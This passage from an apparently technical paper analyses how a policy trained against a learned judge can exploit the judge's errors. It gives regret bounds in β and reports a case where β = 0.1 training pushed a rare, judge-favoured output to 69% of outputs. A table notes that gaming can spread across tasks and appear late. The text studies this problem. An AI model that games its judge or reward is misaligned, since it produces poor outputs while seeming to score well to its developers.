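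Accuracy on the reference model's outputs is much weaker protection. If scores and quality both lie between 0 and 1, ideal training makes an output at most e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model, so regret is at most 2e^(1/β) times the judge's average error on the reference model's outputs. To guarantee regret below 0.05, that error must be below about 0.009 at β = 1 and about 0.000001 at β = 0.1.

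This is a worst case, but the danger is real at small β. In the earlier example, two judges differed only on one rare kind of output. Training at β = 0.1 against the judge that scored that kind higher raised it to 69% of the policy's outputs.

### Which results carry over

| Assumption | How policy training departs from it | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Agents start from a true input and pay to change it | The policy starts from a distribution, and the trainer sets the penalty | Limits on movement, as limits on how rare an exploit can be |
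| Agents' aims come before the classifier | Scores shape the policy's tendencies, and gaming can spread to other tasks | Performative optimality, if the loss includes harm on other tasks |
| Agents are many and separate | One set of weights can carry an exploit to many prompts | Error estimates from random samples of the current policy's outputs |
| Agents know the classifier | The policy sees scores only on outputs it writes, so gaming can appear late | Predicted reactions among outputs that the developer has listed |
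| Outputs depend only on the current judge | A policy that continues from earlier rounds keeps the effects of earlier judges | The basic theory if each round restarts from the same model, and otherwise stable sequences and mixtures |
| The designer wants accurate predictions | The trainer wants good outputs | The search for an optimal judge, with output quality as the goal |
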